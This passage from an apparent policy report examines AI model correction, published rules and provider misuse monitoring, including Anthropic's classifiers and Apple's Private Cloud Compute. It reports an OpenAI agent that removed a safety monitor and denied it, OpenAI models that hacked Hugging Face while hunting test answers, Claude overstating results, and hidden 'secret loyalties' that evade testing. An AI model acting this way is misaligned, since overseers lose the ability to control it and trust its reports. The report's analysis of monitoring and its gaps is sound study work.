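The opposing argument is that society can inspect and correct a few accountable companies more easily than millions of private copies. A government can order one company to change its model, but it cannot find every computer that holds a downloaded copy. Many of the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed preferred early, central action. They gave governments and the developers of general-purpose models most of the responsibility for preventing harm. One compared developers to social media platforms and called platforms "the best point of intervention".

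The GPT-4o case is good evidence that central operators can correct mistakes quickly. Once OpenAI decided to withdraw the update, it did so for everyone in about a day, which no developer could do with an open-weight model.

The episode gives little evidence that outsiders can inspect such updates, because they had almost no chance to see the problem coming. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had put too little in its release notes. It disclosed its testers' doubts on 2 May, after it had withdrawn the update. Someone who had saved earlier answers could have detected a change with a statistical test like the one by Gao and colleagues, but only after the new version had appeared.

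The case also supports Davidson and colleagues' concern about weak testing. OpenAI's checks missed a flaw that became obvious within one weekend of public use. People noticed the flattery quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations, but a secret loyalty would be much harder to find. If a model misbehaved in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 600 random prompts would have a 6% chance of catching it. If each of 500 million users had one conversation, the misbehavior would occur about 50,000 times, but each person affected would see it only once. A model trained to misbehave only in circumstances that testers never try could avoid detection altogether.

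OpenAI's leaders wanted to fix GPT-4o and had the means to do it. If they had inserted a secret loyalty on purpose, they might not have wanted to remove it, and the decision would still have been theirs. Having only a few operators makes correction easier for whoever controls them, so the safety benefit depends on whether outsiders can find problems and force a company to act.

### Published rules

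Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these act as one restraint because outsiders can judge the developers against them. The current version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a guide to good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not cover. It has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

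The Spec also ranks instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build on the model can direct it within those limits, and users can direct it within whatever remains, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Many of the rules are defaults that users can change. A user can ask for a one-sided argument, for example, but the model should not take a side merely because the user seems to want to hear it. That rule addresses one form of the flattery in the April update.

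Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the ranking and the strictest prohibitions basically unchanged from the previous version. He welcomes a new section that requires the model to support human oversight, accept correction and shutdown, and report signs that someone has compromised that oversight. Such a rule could help against a secret loyalty, provided training makes the model follow it.

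But OpenAI writes the highest-ranking rules and can change them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says it does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". It invites public comments on the Spec but makes the final decision itself.

Models also do not always follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

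OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a test with 596 short conversations, in which GPT-5 Thinking judges whether each answer complies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the difference is due to rule changes made after OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe also warn that the test covers simple, everyday requests and gives only a rough picture. It gives little evidence of whether a model would follow the rules if someone tried to make it break them. Still, because the test is public, outsiders can use it to check some of OpenAI's claims.

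### Fixed versions and notice of retirement

Businesses that use OpenAI's models through the API have more protection from sudden changes than people who use ChatGPT. They can choose a version with a date in its name, such as the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024, and keep using it when newer ones come out, which is called version pinning. A company that had pinned an older GPT-4o in its product did not have to adopt the April 2025 update.

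Pinning is optional, and some names in the API point to a model that changes. One of them, "chat-latest", follows the model in ChatGPT. When OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026, the company recommended its GPT-6 models for finished products instead. Customers who pin a version also have to trust that OpenAI has not changed it, because they cannot inspect the weights.

A pinned version lasts only until OpenAI retires it. OpenAI gave API customers six months' notice for some image models, from 2 June to 1 December 2026. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports about three months' notice for the API's chat version of GPT-4o. ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice before GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, though few of them had software to rebuild.

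### Competition and law

Competition also restrains OpenAI. An annoyed user can switch to Claude or Gemini, and fear of losing subscribers may help explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025. But no rival could offer GPT-4o itself. Competition also does little to deter changes that users don't notice, or that they enjoy, as the trial users did in April.

The law could force a company to act when its customers do not. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary measures are insufficient because a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost, while others get most of the benefit. They point out that other dangerous industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability, and describe comparable arrangements for AI as "nascent or absent".

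OpenAI's two accounts of the April update mention no regulator. The company decided by itself to release the update, withdraw it and change its procedures afterwards. It promised to test for sycophancy, block releases over problems with a model's behavior and announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT. Those are sensible responses, but an outside auditor would have to see the test results before each release to know whether OpenAI was keeping the first two promises.

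## Anthropic's detection of a cyber-espionage campaign: what a provider can monitor

A company that serves its own model can see what people do with it, as well as change how it behaves. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

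The group had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, such as searching networks for weaknesses and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

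Anthropic says its systems eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. The company then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and shared information with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its automatic detection of cyberattacks.

Much of the evidence came from the pattern of use. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. It also took in far more text than it wrote, which suggested that it was analyzing stolen data. Anthropic could see that some of Claude's reports overstated its success, for example by listing login details that did not work. The company acknowledges that it can only see how people use Claude, so it would have no record of the group using another developer's model.

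Some security researchers were skeptical. Kevin Beaumont criticized the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organizations need to check whether the same group has attacked them. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than legitimate researchers do. Anthropic gave no evidence for blaming a Chinese state group and did not show how it calculated its 80 to 90% figure. Outsiders could not check either claim, because Anthropic held the records. Anthropic also did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed.

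Anthropic has since become somewhat more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes indicators of compromise for several groups.

### From a flagged request to a banned account

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. They can check a prompt before the model answers and the answer while the model is writing it. The provider can set them to block an exchange or only to record it for investigators.

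Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when real misuse is rare. Suppose a company handles 100 million requests a day, of which one in a million comes from someone trying to build a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest would produce 95 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones. Human reviewers could not check them all, and only about one in 500 would be correct.

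Combining alarms from the same account helps a provider distinguish misuse from false alarms. If false alarms were independent, an account with 100 harmless requests would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing three or more. But they are not independent, because a toxicologist may ask dangerous-sounding questions all day. Repeated alarms therefore justify a closer look at an account but not an automatic ban.

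Investigators also look for links between accounts, such as shared internet addresses, payment methods or tools. Anthropic's 2026 report describes one Chinese-speaking group whose members shared tools and infrastructure and targeted roughly fifty organizations. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and knew that one was interviewing for a job at a security company. Such details are useful to the authorities, but they also show how much a provider can learn about any customer.

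Criminals steal the keys that let a customer's software use a model. The provider then sees the criminals' activity under the customer's name, and banning the account would punish the victim of the theft. Anthropic describes one stolen key that an attacker used for about three weeks, and a campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

Human investigators then have to decide what the evidence means. This is especially difficult in computer security, where attackers and legitimate testers do much of the same work. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which is dedicated to such cases, used Claude extensively to analyze the data in the GTG-1002 investigation.

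Investigators can only review records that the company has kept. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but investigators cannot read earlier conversations to find out whether an alert is part of a campaign. Reconstructing an operation that lasted several days, as Anthropic did, would be much harder.

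If the investigators confirm misuse, the company can close the accounts, warn victims, share information with the police or other AI companies, and train its classifiers on the new case. A ban does not stop someone from opening another account or moving to another provider, so sharing information and training classifiers may matter more than the ban.

### What only the operator can see

A model's operator sees every user's requests and when they were sent, while an outside researcher testing the model sees only their own prompts and the answers they get. If the model reasons before it answers, the operator can also read the full reasoning, even when users see only a summary or nothing. The reasoning may reveal that the model has recognized a request as harmful, or that it is pursuing a goal the user did not set.

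The operator can also monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe, a small program that uses these numbers to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe only has to multiply them by learned weights and add the results.

Running a probe takes very little computing power. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

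Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can build a probe too, because they run the weights themselves. But each probe works only with the model it was trained on, so a host with 50 models would need 50 probes. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't build one.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the few monitoring systems with published overhead figures. Developers write a list of rules, called a "constitution", about what the model may and may not help with, and use it to generate training examples for the classifiers. Anthropic built the classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not cover cyberattacks, so they would not have been the system that caught GTG-1002.

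*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computation needed for inference by 23.7%. It also raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the random sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

The later version added only about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of requests. It checks traffic in two stages. The probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The system then combines the two scores. Because the probe does not refuse anything itself, it can flag too many exchanges without annoying users.

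Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. Testers tried to get past each one, and a "serious flaw" is an attack that worked on most of a set of test questions about weapons:

| System | Added computing cost, compared with the first version | Share of real traffic refused | Serious flaws found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100% | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier that checks prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 9 |
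| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5 |

Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the expensive classifier cuts its cost by a factor of about 18, and a more efficient classifier accounts for most of the remaining saving. The 3.5% in the table fits Anthropic's other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is a little under 1%.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, which come from different kinds of tests. When Cunningham and colleagues reran the older design for their comparison, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the new system's rate was only about a third lower. The two intermediate designs refused even less.

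The evidence for better protection is also weak, because testers found only one serious flaw in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate, they would have found about four on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none.

### Why monitoring favors large companies

Developing classifiers and employing investigators costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. The cost of monitoring per token is therefore

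monitoring cost per token = F/T + r

where F is the fixed cost per year, T is the number of tokens per year, and r is the running cost of checking each token. Cunningham and colleagues reduced r to about 1% of the cost of inference. That took a lot of fixed work, including more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks on the final system alone.

For a small host, F/T is the larger problem. The smallest efficient DeepSeek-style service costs $4.4 million a year in rent and produces about 8.4 trillion output tokens. Employing ten people on monitoring at $200,000 each would raise its costs by 45%, or 24 cents per million output tokens. The same team would add less than half a percent to the costs of a company with 100 times as much traffic.

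A company probably has to be much larger to monitor well than to run inference cheaply. This is true even though larger companies need more investigators, because they get more alarms, and small hosts can save money by using classifiers released by others, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Many of the small hosts on OpenRouter would struggle to compete if every host had to match Anthropic's monitoring, but they can undercut larger rivals by monitoring less if it is optional.

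Size also improves monitoring. A company that handles a large share of all requests is more likely to see several parts of the same campaign, and each case it finds gives it new examples for training its classifiers. If an attacker splits the work evenly among five providers, each sees only a fifth of it.

### Hosts that do less monitoring

Cloud companies often promise customers more privacy, which limits what the companies can investigate. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes the rules for a service on which customers run their own versions of Amazon's Nova models. Amazon may run classifiers on prompts and answers, but it does not store either, and no employee reads them. It uses the classifiers' results to identify repeated violations.

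If Amazon suspects misuse, it can ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access if the customer does not cooperate. When it detects a child sexual abuse image in a customer's input, it blocks the request and may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

This system can detect that an account keeps triggering alarms, but it could not support an investigation like the one into GTG-1002, because Amazon would have no stored conversations to read and would have to rely on what the customer told it. These rules apply to versions of Amazon's own models, so they are not a reliable guide to how it monitors Claude or other companies' models.

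Smaller hosts have a commercial reason to promise even less monitoring. TensorX's promise not to store conversations helped it win Hegghammer's trust, but it would also appeal to someone with something to hide. A host that keeps this promise can still run classifiers on requests as they arrive, but investigators cannot read old requests.

A host may also know little about the people using its models. If an application company sends requests from thousands of users through one account, the host may be unable to tell which requests come from the same user. The application company could tell, but it may have no monitoring team.

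Some operators can see even less. A company that only rents out GPUs can't normally see its customers' prompts, which is why some proposals would require it to check who the customers are. Apple has designed its Private Cloud Compute so that even Apple can't read the requests the system handles.

### The defenders whose requests were blocked

Classifiers can also block people who are responding to an attack. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, and reached some internal datasets and login credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts.

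Hugging Face's security team then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2, ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days.

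A refusal rate of 0.05% across all users would not reveal this kind of problem. Incident responders make up such a small share of the traffic that the average can be very low even if nearly all their requests are refused. They also need help urgently, so they cannot wait for the provider to review their case.

Providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, though someone would have to decide which teams qualify. Hugging Face advises other organizations to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident. Running GLM 5.2 itself also allowed Hugging Face to keep the attack data and the stolen credentials in the log within the company. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

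Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI said that two of its own models had carried out the intrusion, according to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. A developer therefore has to monitor what its models do when it runs them itself, as well as what customers ask of them.

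### Doubts about monitoring inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this internal side of Anthropic's safeguards in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended them to have. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

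They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had left out of the public version.

METR's own access was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove parts of it. They say Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

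Their doubts concern models working inside the company, so they are only indirect evidence of how well Anthropic catches customers' misuse. But Anthropic is less confident about its safeguards on customers' use. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rates safeguards as "likely" to work against most kinds of catastrophic harm from misaligned models inside the company, but only "somewhat likely" to work when customers use the models, although it also rates such harm as less probable there.

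One known failure bears directly on misuse by customers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological threats that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company therefore lowered its rating of the protection it had provided during that period. The article adds that people review only about 50 flagged runs of Anthropic's internal agents each week, so the company relies heavily on automatic monitoring.

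### Misuse that moves elsewhere

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids all of this monitoring, and the economics of inference do little to prevent that. A server with eight H100s can run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, and renting one at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $2,700 a week, which a state espionage group can easily afford. Such a group would use Claude mainly because Claude is better, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

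Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a simple model to work out whom restrictions on a powerful AI model actually delay. If an attacker or defender cannot use it, they look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a comparable open-weight model. The chance that they have found one after t years is

chance of having a substitute = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ measures how quickly they find substitutes. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. The restriction would then hold back defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

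These rates are assumptions, and Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release every model. Restrictions still stop opportunists, who have little ability to find a substitute. Monitoring should likewise work best against people who lack the skill or money to run a model themselves, and worst against groups like GTG-1002. But Anthropic did catch GTG-1002, so even a well-funded group may use a monitored service if the model is good enough.

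### How much misuse companies catch

Anthropic reports that in tests, its first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of a set of attacks on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. The tests used attacks that the company already had, on questions about weapons, so they don't measure how many real criminals Anthropic misses or how well it detects fraud or hacking.

Published cases are not enough to answer the question either. Anthropic's 2026 report describes operations in seven areas, from cyberattacks to scams, but presents them as the most notable cases rather than typical ones. All but one of these cases involved older or smaller Claude models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos. This may be because the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos worked, or because Anthropic missed some misuse of those models.

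A better estimate would compare two independent lists. Suppose Anthropic found 40 campaigns in a year, while victims and security companies found 20 in which the attackers had used Claude. If five campaigns were on both lists, Anthropic caught a quarter of the ones that others found. If it caught the same share of all campaigns, there were about 160. The true total would probably be higher, because careless attackers are easier for everyone to catch.

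Anthropic has not published such a comparison, though its cases sometimes overlap with other companies' findings. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic also found in its investigation of a Russian espionage group.

The second list would be hard to compile because victims rarely know which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack on its systems and its own AI experts to study it, but could not identify the models until OpenAI came forward.

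## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: central hardware its operator cannot look into

Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because it could read what its servers processed and had kept the conversations. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) so that its operator can neither read nor keep users' conversations. PCC handles requests that are too demanding for the models on Apple's phones and computers. It runs in data centers under one company's control, but Apple says even its own administrators cannot see what people send. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 design, in which Apple made both the servers and their chips.

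### Following a request

An iPhone first checks whether its own model can handle a request, such as summarizing a long email. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that proofreading ran locally while summarizing an email went to PCC. The software did not show users where a request was processed, and it had no setting for using only local models.

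The phone then has to prove that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. Apple's Identity Service checks the device and signs a long-lived pass. (Apple calls the pass a token, but it has nothing to do with tokens of text.) It uses a blind signature, which lets the service sign the pass without seeing it. The service publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To get a signature on a number m, the phone picks a random number r and does the following, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n:

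1. It sends m × r^e, which looks random to the service.
2. It receives (m × r^e)^d, which equals m^d × r.
3. It divides by r, which leaves m^d, a valid signature on m.

With the toy values n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2, the phone sends 7, receives 28 and divides by 2 to get 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The service has handled only 7 and 28, so it cannot recognize the 5 or the 14 later. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

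Next, the phone exchanges the long-lived pass for a batch of single-use passes. The service that issues them limits how many each user gets. From then on, all traffic goes through a relay that hides the phone's internet address from Apple. Other companies, including Cloudflare and Fastly, run the relay, according to *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Before it sends the email, the phone requests a list of servers that are likely to be free. Each server has a certificate for its hardware and supplies a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which is called attestation. The phone checks the certificate and looks for the fingerprint in a public log. If either check fails, it sends nothing to that server. Otherwise it encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can open it. Apple's load balancer cannot read the requests it passes on to the servers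 or identify who sent them, so an attacker who had broken into one server could not steer a particular person's requests there.

The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It encrypts its storage with random keys that change at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. Apple's engineers cannot log in remotely, and only a fixed set of approved statistics and log entries can leave the machine.

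| Part of the system | Knows who the user is | Has the internet address | Can read the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside relay | No | Yes | No |
| Load balancer and gateway | No | No | No |
| PCC server | Only if the text reveals it | No | Yes, until it has answered |

According to its privacy notice of September 2026, Apple may still record the approximate size of a request and its answer, the feature used and the time taken, without linking them to an account. If users have agreed to share device analytics, Apple may also collect aggregate trends, including trends in the content. Users can export a report of the requests their device has sent.

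### What outsiders can verify

A public fingerprint is only useful if people can examine the software behind it. Apple promises to publish every version within 90 days of adding it to the log, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the server software on a Mac, source code for some important parts, and rewards of up to $1 million for finding flaws. Apple also had Ernst & Young examine its controls over preparing PCC hardware (Apple, 2026).

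Outside researchers have used this access to find problems. A researcher at the security company Sentry received $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC, according to the company's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Zhou and colleagues found that a thief could use up someone else's allowance, a flaw Apple has since fixed. Dittmar and colleagues found that the service checked passes less strictly than Apple's documentation said, and that a server could link requests from the same device to each other, though not to a name. They also note that outsiders cannot rebuild the published programs from source code to confirm that the two match.

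When Apple announced the system, the security company Trail of Bits raised a more basic objection. Its *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking. PCC should therefore protect users much better against a dishonest employee or a hacker than against Apple itself deciding to break its promise. To break it, Apple would have to log altered server software or change the software on phones. Researchers might notice either change, but they might have to wait up to 90 days to examine a new server version.

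### The same protection on ordinary GPUs

Other companies can get similar protection from confidential computing, which Intel's processors and Nvidia's recent GPUs support. The processor runs the service in a virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with keys the host's software never has. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts data traveling between the processor and GPU or between GPUs. Users can check the attestation before they send anything. The same hardware can hide a model's weights from the company running the machine, which could make developers more willing to let others host their closed models.

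Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from confidential computing by running the same server with the protection on and off. The slowdown was 1 to 3% for well-configured inference, but 30 to 40% with standard software. They work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, but their explanation is specific enough for others to test.

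During decode, the processor sends the GPU many commands, and encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each one. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, sending them one by one made each step 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole series in advance and launched it with a single command, the step took only 4% longer, or about 0.09 milliseconds. Spread across the batch, that delay is 11 microseconds per token with eight users and would be 0.3 microseconds with 300. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds separate overhead, which larger batches do not necessarily reduce per token.

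Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger penalty on an older chip. At a fixed request rate, a protected H100 produced 15% fewer tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% fewer with a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. That raises the cost per token by 18% and 21%, respectively. They did not trace the cause, so better software might recover some of the loss.

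### Sharing a batch inside the boundary

Even a 40% slowdown would be small compared with the savings from batching, which made Llama 3 70B 26 times cheaper per token with 30 users than with one. The cost therefore depends mainly on whether users can still share a machine. They can, because confidential computing isolates the whole machine rather than each user, so the GPU can still read the weights once for a whole batch of requests.

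Wang and colleagues kept up to 100 requests in progress at once on their protected H100. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, an MoE model with 229 billion weights, on four protected GPUs with a slowdown of about 1.5%. Apple also seems to run multiple users' requests on the same machine, since it refers to "shared inference software" on its newest servers, but it has not published its batch sizes. Inside the protected hardware, only software separates one user's data from another's. Apple restarts the shared software frequently, which limits how long any leftover data could survive.

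Two other savings are less certain. One comes from spreading an MoE model's experts over many servers. Asad and Grunseid tested only a single server, and they expect encrypted transfers between servers to be harder to make efficient. The other comes from reusing stored KV caches. A service that deletes a user's data after each reply could keep the cache for an application's standard instructions, but not for the user's earlier messages. The loss would be greatest for agents, which have long histories.

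### Google, WhatsApp and Apple's move to Google's servers

Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for features on Pixel phones. Google now plans to add a memory on its servers that follows users across devices, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026). This memory would make the assistant more useful, but the service would have to protect personal data for months or years instead of the seconds it takes to answer a request.

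Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, handles optional tasks for WhatsApp users, such as summarizing unread messages. It also uses anonymous passes, an outside relay and confidential computing. Meta built it because WhatsApp promises that Meta cannot read people's messages, and sending them to an ordinary AI server would break that promise.

Apple no longer runs PCC only on its own hardware. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding requests would go to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers. Apple built its new models with the technology behind Gemini, and *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes the new Siri's model as a custom Gemini model. Apple executives said that Siri does not use the systems that serve Gemini to Google's own customers (MacTechNews, *Federighi und Co. über die enge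 Google-Kooperation*). In July, Apple added a notice for features that send data to Google's cloud (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*).

Apple still approves all the software on these servers, and its devices trust only approved software. It keeps a tamper-evident list of the hardware and, for components that could leak user data, requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors. This partly answers Trail of Bits' objection, because Apple no longer owns all the keys. Apple also says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, since an attacker who controls the surrounding system might infer secrets from clues such as timing. But the full protections were to arrive gradually over the summer, and Apple promised the updated security guide for later in the year.

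By late 2026, Apple was renting computing power from one of the largest chip owners while trying to prevent that owner from seeing any of the requests. The arrangement does not spread control over the model's behavior, because Apple chooses the model for everyone who uses PCC, just as OpenAI does for ChatGPT.

### Where monitoring can still happen

PCC does not keep users' conversations, so investigators have none to read and Apple has none to hand over. Any check for misuse has to run on the user's device or inside the protected server, or rely on account data such as usage volume and payment.

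| Where the check happens | What it can catch | Cost to privacy | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | Known harmful material and patterns in one person's requests | Small if it only blocks requests, large if it reports the user | Researchers who take the device's software apart |
| Protected server | Individual harmful requests and answers | Small if it only refuses, larger if it sends out alarms | Researchers who inspect the published software |
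| Account data | Heavy use, linked accounts and suspicious payments | Content stays private, but the company can tie use to a person | Mainly the company, though outsiders can test usage limits |

A phone can check a request before encrypting it and compare it with earlier requests without sending them anywhere. But people strongly object to devices that inspect their owners' data. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on the phone for known child abuse images before uploading them, but later dropped it after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material. Skilled users can also get around such checks. Dittmar and colleagues switched off some of a Mac's protections and used it to send their own requests to PCC, although Apple had reserved that access for its own apps.

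A check inside the protected server is harder to avoid. The server has the full text and the model's activations, so it could run a probe and classifier like Anthropic's with little extra compute. Researchers could use the published software to confirm that the check only refuses requests and doesn't report them, whereas users of ordinary services have to trust the company on this.

However, publishing the classifier would let attackers practice against a copy on their own machines, where no one would notice their failed attempts. Apple could publish the program and keep the classifier's weights secret, but then outsiders could not tell what it blocks. No human could review the refusals, so Apple could not find false alarms and correct the classifier.

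A server could also send an alarm without the text. Each request to PCC contains the phone's long-lived pass, which Apple included so that it could act against abuse in the future. For example, the server could count the alarms for each pass and block the pass after the third alarm, without learning the owner's name. According to Apple's documentation, it does not yet use the pass this way. Someone would have to store the counts, so the service would no longer erase all data about a user. Apple would also first have to fix the weak checking of passes and make sure that someone using a stolen pass could not get its owner blocked.

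Volume limits are the one check of this kind that Apple clearly uses. In June 2026, Apple opened the PCC model to outside apps with fewer than two million downloads, with a daily limit for each user and a higher one for subscribers to its iCloud+ storage service. The change made the model easier for researchers to test, but it also created more opportunities for misuse. A daily limit would hamper a high-volume operation like GTG-1002's, but it would not stop someone who needs only a few answers about a weapon. If that person had a paid subscription, Apple would know who they are but not what they asked.

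## Proposals to make cloud providers check their customers: where the law can look

Like Apple with its paying subscribers, companies that only rent out GPUs know who their customers are but normally not what they ask the models they run. They also know how many chips each customer uses. Several US proposals would make these companies verify their customers' identities or report some of what those customers do.

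### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to tell the department when one of these customers trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), each report would have included the fact that the training run took place and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses.

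The reporting duty applied to models that met two conditions. The first was technical, and a general-purpose model with tens of billions of weights could meet it. The second was having capabilities that could aid or automate malicious activity, such as denial-of-service attacks or misinformation. A cloud company can estimate a model's size from the hardware a customer rents, but the draft did not explain how to judge its capabilities and left that to the Secretary of Commerce.

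The reports covered only training, so a foreign customer who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on rented GPUs would not have triggered one.

The proposal was based on two executive orders, one from Donald Trump's first term and one that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, the source of the reporting duty. As of fall 2025, Lu still describes the rule as a draft.

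### Bills in Congress and a rule on chips abroad

Congress has since considered a much weaker version of the reporting duty. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the government's power over chip exports to cover the remote use of chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) described that bill on 4 December as still forthcoming.

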